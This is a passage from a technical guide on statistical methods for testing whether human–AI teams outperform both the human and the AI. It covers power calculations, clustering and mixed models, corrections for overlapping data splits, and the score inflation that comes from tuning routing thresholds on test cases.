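A pilot study can estimate the share of discordant items. The experiment should be planned around the smallest gain that would justify using the team, because planning around an earlier published success is risky. Xu and colleagues based their plan on Jain and colleagues' results, in which routing scored 89.3% and the AI alone 87.7%. In their simulations, 90% power required 250 items to compare humans with the AI, but 1,500 to compare the routed team with the AI. Their team led the AI by only 0.4 points on 952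 test items. Detecting a true gain that small with 80% power would take nearly 10,000 items, even if only 2% were discordant.

### Power for both comparisons

The min test passes only if both comparisons succeed. If each has 90% power, each fails 10% of the time. In the worst case the two failures never coincide, so the chance of passing both is 80%. It would be 81% if the comparisons were independent, and it is usually somewhat higher in practice because a team score that is high by chance helps in both comparisons.

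To guarantee 90% power for the min test, each comparison needs 95% power, which raises the number of cases in the example from 3,150 to about 3,900. If the team is far ahead of one member, the comparison with that member will almost never fail, and 3,150 cases are enough. The gain and the discordant share usually differ between the two comparisons, so the evaluator should calculate n for each and use the larger.

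### What more cases, people and runs buy

The formula counts independent cases. If 47 people judge the same 50 cases, they produce 2,350 answers but usually much less evidence than 2,350 separate cases would, because of clustering. Roughly, the squared standard error of the gain is a sum:

variation between people / number of people + variation between cases / number of cases + variation between runs / number of runs + remaining noise / number of answers

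The experiment needs enough people for its result to apply reliably to new people and enough cases for it to apply reliably to new cases, and more of one can't make up for too few of the other. For example, if the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, an average gain estimated from nine people has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many cases they judge. For the same reason, three readers were too few in Hillis and Schartz's example, even with 2,000 cases.

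In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, teams beat their better member by 3.5 and 4.9 points on two review-sentiment tasks, and by 4.3 points on questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment, treating the items as a sample from a larger population, and the result held for both sentiment tasks but not for the LSAT. They found a shortage of cases, as the AI got only 23 items wrong across the three tasks. Recruiting more people to answer the same items would not have helped much.

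Extra model runs usually cost the least of the three, but they only average out the AI's randomness. In the inventory experiment, 100 runs per game gave the AI's average profit a margin of error of 0.007, compared with 0.020 for the teams. Unlimited runs would have reduced the margin of error for the difference between them by only about 6%. Runs matter more when they produce the advice people see. If everyone sees advice from the same run, the team's score depends partly on how good that run happened to be, so it is better to show different people advice from different runs.

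## Comparing results across repeated cases, people and model runs

The simple formulas for the min test overstate the evidence when answers share cases, people or model runs. The size of the overstatement depends on what the evaluator repeated and on the wider population the claim is about.

| What the evaluator repeats | What the repeats represent |
|---|---|
| Cases | Other cases from the same source |
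| People | Other people with similar training and experience |
| Model samples | Other answers the same model could give to the same prompts |
| Training seeds | Other models trained in the same way on the same data |
| Data splits | Other ways of dividing the same dataset into training and test cases |

A hundred samples from a model on one scan show only how consistent the model is on that scan. Variation across ten training seeds matters to a company that will retrain its model every month, but not to a hospital buying one finished version. New splits change the training data and the test cases, but both still come from the same dataset, so the results can't show how the team would do on another hospital's patients.

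If a language model judges open-ended answers, the scores also depend partly on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Collecting more answers with the same judge made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed around a score that the choice of judge had shifted.

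An evaluator can also limit the claim to the people or cases in the study. Hillis and Schartz allow claims about only the study's own readers, or about new readers but only the study's own cases. They ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover and why.

The right error bar depends on whether the claim is about new problems or only the ones tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, five times each. Treating a model's 495 answers as independent typically gave an interval half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, because five attempts at one problem mostly have the same result. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, the same interval was twice as wide as it should be, because only the variation between attempts matters. With correct intervals for new problems,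 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Pairing helps because of the last term in the variance of a difference:

Var(team − AI) = Var(team) + Var(AI) − 2 Cov(team, AI)

Suppose the team's score and the AI's each have a standard error of 3 points. If they come from separate cases, they are uncorrelated and their difference has a standard error of 4.2 points. If they come from the same cases and have a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 2.7. An evaluator using separate cases would need two and a half times as many for each score to get the same precision.

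The covariance removes the difficulty that the team and the AI share. It doesn't remove differences in which cases each finds hard, or the randomness in a model's answers. With n cases and K runs on each, the variance of the average difference is

(V_case + V_run / K) / n

where V_case is the variance of the true difference from case to case, and V_run is the variance from run to run on the same case. More runs reduce only the second part, while more cases reduce both. The table assumes that the true difference has a standard deviation of 30 points between cases and that the run-to-run noise has one of 40 points.

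| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.9 points |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 5.5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

A thousand runs on 30 cases give a very precise estimate of the difference on those cases, but for new cases the estimate is only about half as precise as one from a single run on 300 cases.

Recent measurements on language models seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%, because the models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164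 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models was about 11 points, or 8 when their results were paired by question. Pairing the results and averaging many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured single scores, where differences in difficulty dominate. Pairing removes most of that variation but not the run-to-run noise, which then makes up a larger share. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's answers less random than the temperatures between 0.7 and 1 at which Wang usually found run-to-run noise to be the larger part of the variation.

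Lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs is a mistake unless the team will use the model at that temperature. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

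Extra runs will probably help less for human–AI teams than they did in Wang's comparisons. People and models agree less than two models do about which cases are hard, so pairing removes less of the variation between cases. Evaluators also can't sample fresh answers from a person as they can from a model because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

A small pilot can settle how many runs to use. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate both kinds of variance. The most efficient number of runs per case is then

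√(V_run / V_case × cost of a new case / cost of a run)

On their benchmark, V_run was about 0.28 times V_case, so five runs per problem would be best only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. That ratio is plausible for medical cases that need expert labels and a panel of clinicians, so several runs per case may make sense there even though each extra run adds little.

### 4,336 ratings on 30 cases

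In the ulcerative colitis study, the team outperformed the clinicians alone (z = 3.6) and the AI alone (z = 6.2), but both z-values assume that about 145 ratings of each case were independent.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With m ratings per case, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences (+1, 0 or −1) for two ratings of the same case. Every rating counts as separate evidence if ρ is 0, while all the ratings of a case together count as one if ρ is 1.

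Dividing z by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected z. For the comparison with the human, the corrected z falls below 1.96 when the design effect exceeds (3.58 / 1.96)², or 3.3. With 145 ratings per case, this happens when ρ is above about 0.016. For the comparison with the AI, it happens when ρ is above about 0.06.

Neither figure is high. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured correlations in whether models succeed on related problems. The correlation was 0.74 for variants of the same mathematics question. It was typically only 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project, which is still twice the level at which the colitis team's lead over the clinicians would stop being significant. (Correlations between differences can be smaller than correlations between scores, so the comparison is loose.)

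Campagner and colleagues published pattern counts that allow a more direct estimate. The AI's advice was right for 3,467 of the 4,336 ratings (80.0%), which is consistent with the AI giving everyone the same advice and being right on 24 of the 30 cases. If so, the ratings divide as follows.

| | Ratings | Team minus human | Team minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cases with right advice | 3,467 | +4.6 points | −10.4 points |
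| 6 cases with wrong advice | 869 | −10.2 points | +62.8 points |

The team's gains vary so much between the two groups of cases that the ratings can't be independent. Even if all cases within each group were alike, ρ would be about 0.04 for the comparison with the human and 0.41 for the comparison with the AI. The z values would fall to 1.4 and 0.8, and the team would fail the min test on both comparisons. Any variation between cases within a group would lower the z values further. With 30 cases, the AI's accuracy has a standard error of 7.3 points, so the team's 4.3-point lead over it is weak evidence.

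One objection is that the AI was simulated. If its designers set it to be wrong on exactly six cases, the share of wrong advice wasn't left to chance, and only the variation within each group should count. The published counts don't show how large that variation is. Fixing the mix of cases can make a large difference. Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals for a mathematics test contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. So the colitis result may be significant for an AI that is wrong on exactly a fifth of cases, but that wouldn't make it significant for a real AI whose accuracy on new cases is uncertain.

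An evaluator with the case-level data wouldn't need to estimate ρ. The simplest analysis is to average the differences on each case and run a paired t-test on the 30 averages. Miller's clustered standard error gives nearly the same answer and allows unequal numbers of ratings. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each difference and adds up the results within each case. The evaluator then squares each case's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of ratings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates paired and clustered comparisons using decades-old methods.

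Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

Thirty cases are also too few for the usual error bars to be reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars tend to be much too small with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend Bayesian and other small-sample methods instead. In the extreme case where an AI gets all 30 cases right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while an exact 95% interval runs from 88% to 100%.

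### When both people and cases vary

Grouping the ratings by case doesn't account for differences between people, so a claim about both new people and new cases needs a different analysis.

A mixed-effects model includes both kinds of variation by describing the chance of a right answer as a sum of effects:

log-odds of a right answer = condition + person + case + person × condition + case × condition

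The condition is whether the person works with or without the AI. The person and case terms are random effects, meaning the statistical model treats the people and cases in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. The two terms with a multiplication sign allow the AI's help to be larger for some people or cases than for others.

Those last two terms are easy to leave out but essential for a comparison. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the simplest version of the model, which gives each group its own average so that results from a few days of defence testing can apply to other days. That may be enough to estimate one score, but when the same people judge the same cases in both conditions, the person and case averages mostly cancel. A model without the two interaction terms treats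 the AI's effect on the odds as the same factor for every person and case, and its standard error can be almost as small as one that ignores clustering.

Mixed models suit right-or-wrong answers, especially when people judge different numbers of cases or the evaluator wants to adjust for practice. They also separate the sources of variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 22 language models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, gives an example in which models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their results varied more from question to question on one task and more between attempts at the same question on the other. The mixed models also gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but required more assumptions. Mixed-model estimates are in log-odds, so the evaluator has to convert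 them into percentage points to get the complementarity effect.

The Obuchowski–Rockette method is the usual choice in medical imaging, where the measure is often the area under the ROC curve. That area can't be calculated from a single answer, so the method starts from one score per reader in each condition. It treats each score as the sum of a condition effect, a reader effect, an interaction between them, and an error due to the particular cases. The errors are correlated because everyone read the same cases. The evaluator can estimate the correlations by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating the scores.

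With r readers, the model implies that the difference between conditions has a variance of

(2 / r) × [V_interaction + V_error − C₁ + (r − 1)(C₂ − C₃)]

Here C₁ is the covariance between the errors of one reader in the two conditions, C₂ between two readers in the same condition, and C₃ between two readers in different conditions. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2(C₂ − C₃), the part that comes from the choice of cases.

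In Hillis and Schartz's MRI data, one kind of scan had an average area of 0.941 and the other 0.897. The difference of 0.044, measured on more than a hundred patients, narrowly misses significance because its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.088. The standard method needs an adjustment for the comparison with the AI alone, because the AI has no readers and its single score varies only with the cases.

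Different measures in the same study can require different statistical methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of radiologists reading with and without an AI, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the ROC area, mixed models for accuracy, and a Wilcoxon test for reading times.

The two-way bootstrap, also called the pigeonhole bootstrap, resamples both people and cases:

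1. Draw a new sample of people, with replacement.
2. Separately draw a new sample of cases, with replacement.
3. Keep every answer that a selected person gave to a selected case. If the person came up twice and the case three times, count the answer six times.
4. Recalculate the team's gain over each member, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

Like other bootstraps, this one works well for unusual measures. It slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts the noise in individual answers about three times, but this rarely matters when there are many answers.

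Model runs need to be resampled differently from people's answers. Zhou and colleagues resampled problems, then resampled runs separately within each problem. This is correct for independent model samples because the third answer to one problem has no connection with the third answer to another. But the same person answers many cases and may be good or bad at all of them. Resampling people's answers separately within each case would ignore that pattern and make the interval too narrow.

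Bootstrapping cannot make up for having very few people or cases. Qiu tested bootstrap intervals made by resampling whole software projects, in tests whose 40 tasks all came from a few projects. With two projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, they never did, because every resample was the same.

Many studies resample only the cases. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, but their intervals for the panels' accuracy are based on the questions alone. These intervals show how much the results might change with other questions, but don't fully account for the variation other raters might introduce.

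### Overlapping data splits

If a team includes a router or a model that needs training, an evaluator often randomly splits the data into training and test cases, records the scores, and repeats with new splits. For example, the evaluator might use ten splits, each with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and calculate the team's lead over each member on each split.

An ordinary paired t-test divides the average lead by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ten leads divided by √10. This assumes that the ten leads are independent. But any two training sets share about 90% of their cases, and some cases appear in several test sets. A dataset that happens to favour the team will therefore favour it on most splits.

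The Nadeau–Bengio correction allows for this overlap by using a larger standard error:

standard deviation × √(1 / number of splits + test cases / training cases)

With ten 90/10 splits, the square root is √(1/10 + 1/9), or 0.46, instead of 0.32.

| Comparison | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Ordinary t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team minus AI | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 2.6 | 1.8 |
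| Team minus human | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 4.0 | 2.7 |

With ten splits, a one-sided test at the 0.025 level requires t to exceed 2.26. The team passes the min test before the correction but fails it afterwards, because its lead over the AI is no longer significant.

Adding splits makes the ordinary test much more misleading. With 100 splits and the same means and standard deviations, the ordinary t for the comparison with the AI would rise to 8.3, although the evaluator has collected no new data. The corrected t would rise to 2.4 and could never exceed 2.5, because the second part of the formula doesn't shrink as splits are added. More splits reduce the error from how the dataset happened to be divided, but not the error from which cases happened to be in it. The correction is approximate because it assumes that the correlation between results on different splits equals the share of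 data used for testing, which is 10% here, and the true correlation may be higher or lower.

The correction could change published results. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) trained an AI and a router to work with people who labelled passages from biomedical papers. They randomly split 1,000 passages five times, each time keeping 30% for testing. Each right answer earned one point, and each use of a person deducted a fixed fraction of a point. With a deduction of 0.05, the team averaged 237.5 points, against 235.3 for people alone and 231.2 for the AI alone. Only the team's lead over the AI was significant, so it failed the min test even without a correction.

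When a person cost 0.1, the team averaged 239.7, against 220.3 for people alone and 231.2 for the AI, and both leads were significant. The published standard errors give t values of about 4.4 and 3.5. With five 70/30 splits, the correction multiplies each standard error by 1.77, reducing the t values to about 2.5 and 2.0. The test Gao and colleagues used requires 2.3, so the team's lead over the AI would no longer be significant. This is a rough calculation, because they compared the scores as separate samples. A paired analysis might well make that lead significant again if every method used the same splits.

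### Counting wins across runs

Some evaluators report how many runs the team won. The sign test turns this count into a p-value by treating each run as a coin toss. With ten runs, nine wins give a one-sided p of 0.011 and eight give 0.055, so the team needs at least nine wins against each member to pass the min test at 0.025.

The sign test ignores the size of the wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of that information by ranking the differences from smallest to largest, regardless of direction, and comparing the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. Suppose the team wins eight runs and loses two. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.055 whichever two runs the team loses, but the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.005 if the losses are the two smallest differences and 0.22 if they are the two largest.

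The right test depends on the claim. The sign test checks whether the team is better in most runs, and a t-test checks whether it is better on average. The Wilcoxon test is often more sensitive than the sign test, but it assumes that, without a real advantage, gains and losses of the same size would be equally likely. That assumption is doubtful for a team that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot.

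All of these tests need independent runs. The team can win on ten overlapping splits because of the same few cases, and the same can happen with ten model samples on 30 cases. Ten wins out of ten would then be good evidence that the team will win an eleventh run on the same data, but the team could still lose on new cases.

Beating each member in most runs also doesn't mean beating both in most runs. Suppose a team beats the human in nine runs out of ten and the AI in nine out of ten. Each count is significant by the sign test. But if the two losses fall in different runs, the team beats both members in only eight, which is not significant. An evaluator who wants to claim that the team usually beats both at once should count a run as a win only if the team beats both members in that run.

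## Tuning the team without inflating its score

The tests described so far assume that the evaluator chose one version of the team before seeing any scores. But a team has many adjustable parts, such as the confidence below which a case goes to a person, the AI's prompt, the screen that displays the advice, and the rule for combining answers. An evaluator who tries several versions on the test cases and reports the best one will usually overstate its accuracy, because luck affects which version scores highest.

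This happens even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the AI is far better than the human, so only the comparison with the AI matters, and none of the routing rules an evaluator tries is better than the AI alone. Each rule is discordant with the AI on 100 of 1,000 cases, so its measured lead has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The table gives the average lead of the best-scoring rule and the chance that this rule passes a one-sided test at 0.025.

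| Rules tried | Best lead, unrelated rules | Chance of passing | Best lead, correlation of 0.8 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 12% | 0.5 points | 6% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 40% | 0.8 points | 11% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 92% | 1.1 points | 18% |

On new cases, the winning rule's expected lead is zero in every row.

The last two columns are more realistic for thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds send almost the same cases to people, so their scores rise and fall together, and trying more of them inflates the best score only slightly. Trying several interfaces is riskier because evaluators usually test each one on different people, and one group may be better at the task than another.

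Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own software, which tries dozens of statistical models on a dataset and keeps the best. The software originally chose models by their scores on the test cases. In new searches, they recorded the score under that rule and the score when the software chose models using separate validation cases. Choosing on the test cases inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a formula for unrelated scores predicts. But it raised the share of datasets on which the software beat both its rivals from 32.7% to 37.5%, because the programs were often nearly tied. Human–AI teams often lead their better member by only a point or two, so a small inflation can also change whether a team appears to beat both members.

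The problem is worse in small samples. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In every sample, they picked the questionnaire score that best separated depressed people from the rest. On average, this overstated sensitivity by 6.4 points in samples of 100 people, of whom about ten were depressed, and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000.

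### A fact-checker with a threshold of 0.62

Jain and colleagues chose their routing threshold on the same cases they used to score the team. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority judgment was the reference label. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. It made 50 attempts per sentence, of which about 33 on average had the right format, and its confidence reflected how often those 33 or so agreed. Separately, 475 online workers rated the sentences without the AI's help, giving about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence.

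The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. The routing rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. That difference accounts for the team's entire lead over the AI, 89.3% to 87.7%.

The reported p-value for that lead is 0.012, but it was calculated as if the threshold of 0.62 had been fixed in advance. Jain and colleagues chose it from the few thresholds at which the team's accuracy peaked on these same sentences, and they name the lack of a separate tuning set as a key limitation.

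Searching through the thresholds probably inflated the team's lead only modestly. A lead of 1.6 points with p = 0.012 implies a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the search were equivalent to trying five unrelated rules, it would add about 0.7 points to the lead by chance. The real figure is likely lower because the thresholds overlap so much, and the team beat the AI at a range of them, not only at 0.62.

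In a partial check, also in the appendix, Jain and colleagues later collected new ratings of the same sentences, and the team scored 90.3% with the threshold still at 0.62. The best threshold for the new ratings, 0.70, gave 90.4%, so the success of 0.62 did not depend on the first set of ratings. But the sentences, the AI's verdicts and its confidence scores were unchanged. If the AI happened to do unusually badly on these 280 sentences, that would favor the team in both rounds. The check is fairly good evidence that routing works with other raters, but the threshold has not been tested on new sentences.

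### How practice changed the value of assistance

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared unaided raters with raters given one of nine forms of assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. On the 280 routed sentences, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023).

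This was the only significant improvement among the nine. Holm's method would require the smallest of nine p-values to be below 0.0056, so the result is weak evidence on its own, though the details make it more plausible. Evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy even more where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, evidence raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, which was not significant.

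After picking the evidence-only version, they sensibly collected more ratings with it. When the majority of these ratings decided the routed sentences, the team scored 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% it scored with unaided raters (p = 0.001). However, the two figures come from different rounds, and the later round was open to people who had already practised the task. In a third round, assisted and unaided raters did the task at the same time. Every team score in the table uses the threshold of 0.62 and a majority vote.

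| Round | Help with the routed sentences | Individual accuracy on the 280 | Team accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | – | 89.3% |
| Second | None | 67.3% | – |
| Second | Evidence only | 73.3% | – |
| Follow-up | Evidence only | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third | None | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third | Evidence only | – | 90.5% |
| Third | Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

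By the third round, unaided raters did about as well as raters with evidence had done earlier. Evidence added only 0.2 points to the team's score, while the AI's full output lowered it by 1.4. So practice may explain a good part of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Some raters may also have seen the same sentences in an earlier round.

The case for routing is stronger than that for evidence, because the routed team scored above the AI's 87.7% in every round, even with the form of help that made people perform worse.

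### Thresholds fitted on separate cases

Shi and colleagues fitted their thresholds on training items and scored the teams on 3,163 other items. Two of their eight datasets supplied no training items. The researchers kept items from the same conversation on the same side of the split so that they would not tune the thresholds on near-copies of the test items.

They tried three kinds of routing rule. One chose whichever member was more confident, another chose the human when the AI's confidence fell below a fitted threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict which member was right. They also varied how they measured the AI's confidence, for example by asking the AI or by checking how often five of its answers agreed. Combining these measures with the different datasets, models and forms of assistance gave 260 configurations. For each, they compared the rule with the best test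 score to the better of the human and the AI. On average, the rule scored 0.3 points lower. This average slightly overstates the rules' performance, because each was chosen by its test score.

Some teams did better than the average suggests. One team used the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or a panel of unaided people. Across all the test items, it scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for the panel. The 95% interval for its lead over Sonnet excludes zero, and its rule had no threshold to fit. However, the interval doesn't correct for the fact that twelve teams were compared.

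Pooling the items also hides losses on particular datasets. On SafeAgentBench, the same team scored 79.3%, above Sonnet's 78.3% but below the panel's 84.7%. The biggest success was on the fact-finding questions, where the best Sonnet team scored 86.2%, five points above Sonnet and almost six above the panel. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on those questions, so an organisation with access to both models would have done better without the team.

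Fitting often produced rules that barely used people. With Gemini and unaided panels, the rule based on both confidence scores chose Gemini every time, and the threshold rule sent only 54 of the 3,163 items to the panel. Neither team's performance could therefore differ much from Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing rules written in plain English, based on the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had found in other tasks. GPT-5.4-mini read each question and either answered it or passed it to people. The team averaged 1.1 points below GPT-5.4-mini with these instructions alone and 1.2 points below with worked examples added. Neither version significantly beat both the AI and the people on any dataset. On Liar's Bench, the instructions-only version beat the AI by 4.6 points but trailed the people by 7.0. A rule can fail on new tasks even when its designers never looked at the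 test items.

The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast between the 1.6-point gain in the fact-checking study and this average loss to selection on the test cases. Jain and colleagues studied a single task, using an AI trained for it, with 50 attempts and about 5.5 human ratings per sentence. Shi and colleagues fitted rules across several unrelated tasks, using general-purpose models, with five attempts and three human ratings per item. Shi and colleagues' confidence scores may also have been less useful. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time.

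A cleaner test would use the fact-checking data alone. An evaluator could choose the threshold on a random half of the sentences, score the team on the other half, and repeat this many times. The drop in the team's lead from the tuning half to the scoring half would show how much choosing the threshold inflated the result.

### How to tune and test a team

The simplest way to avoid inflating the team's score is to split the cases before any tuning. The evaluator chooses the threshold, prompt, interface and combination rule on one part, then freezes them and scores the team once on the other. The evaluator should put the same effort into tuning the AI alone. If the evaluator tries 20 prompts for the team and one for the AI alone, some of the team's lead may come from the extra tuning.

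When there are too few cases to split, nested cross-validation lets the evaluator use all of them for both purposes:

1. Divide the cases into, say, ten groups and set one aside.
2. Choose the threshold using only the other nine groups. If the team includes a model that needs training, train it and compare thresholds by cross-validation within those nine.
3. Apply the chosen threshold to the group set aside, and record the scores of the team, the human and the AI.
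4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside in turn, and average the results.

The threshold may change from one group to the next, so the average describes the tuning method rather than any one threshold.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed the need for the outer loop with simulated data. They created datasets of 40 patients, each with 6,000 random gene measurements unrelated to the patient's diagnosis, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. After they tuned one type of classifier by ordinary cross-validation, its estimated error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to the true error.

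This method suits thresholds and combination rules but is much less practical for interfaces, since each one requires new answers from people.

An evaluator who tests several finished teams and plans to report any that succeed needs to correct for testing more than one. Each team's p-value is the larger of the two from its min test. If three teams have p-values of 0.006, 0.015 and 0.020, all three would pass separately at 0.025. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.0083, so the first team passes, and the next with 0.0125, so the second fails. The procedure stops there, so the third team also fails.

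Holm's method controls false claims but leaves the winner's estimated gain too high. Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) provides confidence intervals that account for having selected the winner, regardless of how the candidates' scores are related. Other methods try to correct the estimate itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations that the bias is largest in small samples and near-ties, where some corrections overshoot and make the winner look worse than it is. When one candidate is clearly ahead, correction is usually unnecessary.

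All these corrections depend on knowing how many versions the evaluator tried. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that privately testing 20 variants and publishing only the best raised the expected top score by about 50 rating points. Readers who see only the published result can't tell that the other 19 existed. Before opening the test set, the evaluator should register one primary comparison, naming the exact version of the team and both of its members, and list the versions tried during tuning. The report can include other comparisons if it labels them exploratory.

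The last step is a replication with new cases, people and model runs. Its sample size should depend on the smallest gain worth having, not on the winning score from the tuning stage.

The replication should run the whole workflow instead of applying the rule to stored answers, because routing can change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports an experiment with 226 people in which those given mostly one class of case, as a router might send them, were less accurate overall than those given a balanced mix. A threshold that looks best on answers from people who judged every case may therefore do worse once people see only the cases that are hard for the AI.

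## Judging a team that is better than each member but not reliably so

Many careful evaluations end with the team slightly ahead of both members but no clear verdict. This can happen in five ways, and each supports a different conclusion:

1. The team scored higher, but the interval for its gain includes zero. The team did better on these cases, and it may or may not do better on others.
2. The team significantly beat one member but not the other. It improves on the member it beat, and the other comparison is still open.
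3. The team gained on average but did worse in many runs, on many tasks or with many people. The average holds for that mix and may not hold for another.
4. The gain is real but costs more than it is worth. The team has complementarity, and there is still no reason to use it.
5. The study was too small to tell a useful gain from none. It supports no conclusion about the team, although it can help in planning a larger study.

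A single result can fit several of these descriptions.

### Four more right answers out of 952

The team that Xu and colleagues built by routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini is a good example. They started with 1,886 items, dropped 300 that were too easy for the AI, and used 634 to fit their routing thresholds. On the remaining 952, the team scored 69.3% with the best routing rules, against 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the majority vote of unaided people. The team was far better than the people but only four items better than the AI. Three of those items came from a set of 180 fact-finding questions and one from a set of graduate-level science questions. The team and the AI scored the same on the other six sets.

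How much evidence four items provide depends on how many items were discordant, which the published scores don't show. Suppose it was 5%. This is an assumption, but it can't be much too low, because the teams used the AI's own answer on 93–99% of items and could differ from it only on the rest. Then about 48 items were discordant, with the team right on 26 and the AI on 22, and

z = (26 − 22) / √48 ≈ 0.6

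The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. If only 2% of items were discordant, it would run from about −0.5 to 1.3. If 5% were discordant, the test would need about 24,500 items, by the earlier power formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small and estimate that it had 5.4% power to detect the observed gain. That figure adds little to the interval, because power calculated from an observed gain is always low when the gain is far from significant.

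They also analysed the 122 test items on which the AI was least confident, where the result depended on how they counted the human answers. With majority votes, no team was significantly better than people alone. When they counted each person's answers separately, all three kinds of team beat both the people and the AI (p < 0.001).

The significant result is hard to reconcile with the scores. On these items the AI was right 37.7% of the time and individual people 28.4%, so the AI's odds of being right were about 1.5 times theirs. The statistical model put the ratio at 1.03, which would make the AI hardly better than the people. If the statistical model underestimates the AI's performance, it will overestimate the teams' lead over it. With the threshold rules, the teams scored between 38% and 40%, at most about two points above the AI. Basing a claim of complementarity on this analysis would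 be unwise.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above the threshold means the data are compatible with no gain, but they may be equally compatible with a useful gain. In the routing study, the observed gain of 0.4 points is halfway between 0 and 0.8, so a true gain of 0.8 points would fit the data as well as no gain. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an article for life and natural scientists, describes how researchers still routinely report such results as "no difference", despite long-standing warnings. A real effect can easily fail to reach significance when the sample is small or the data vary a lot.

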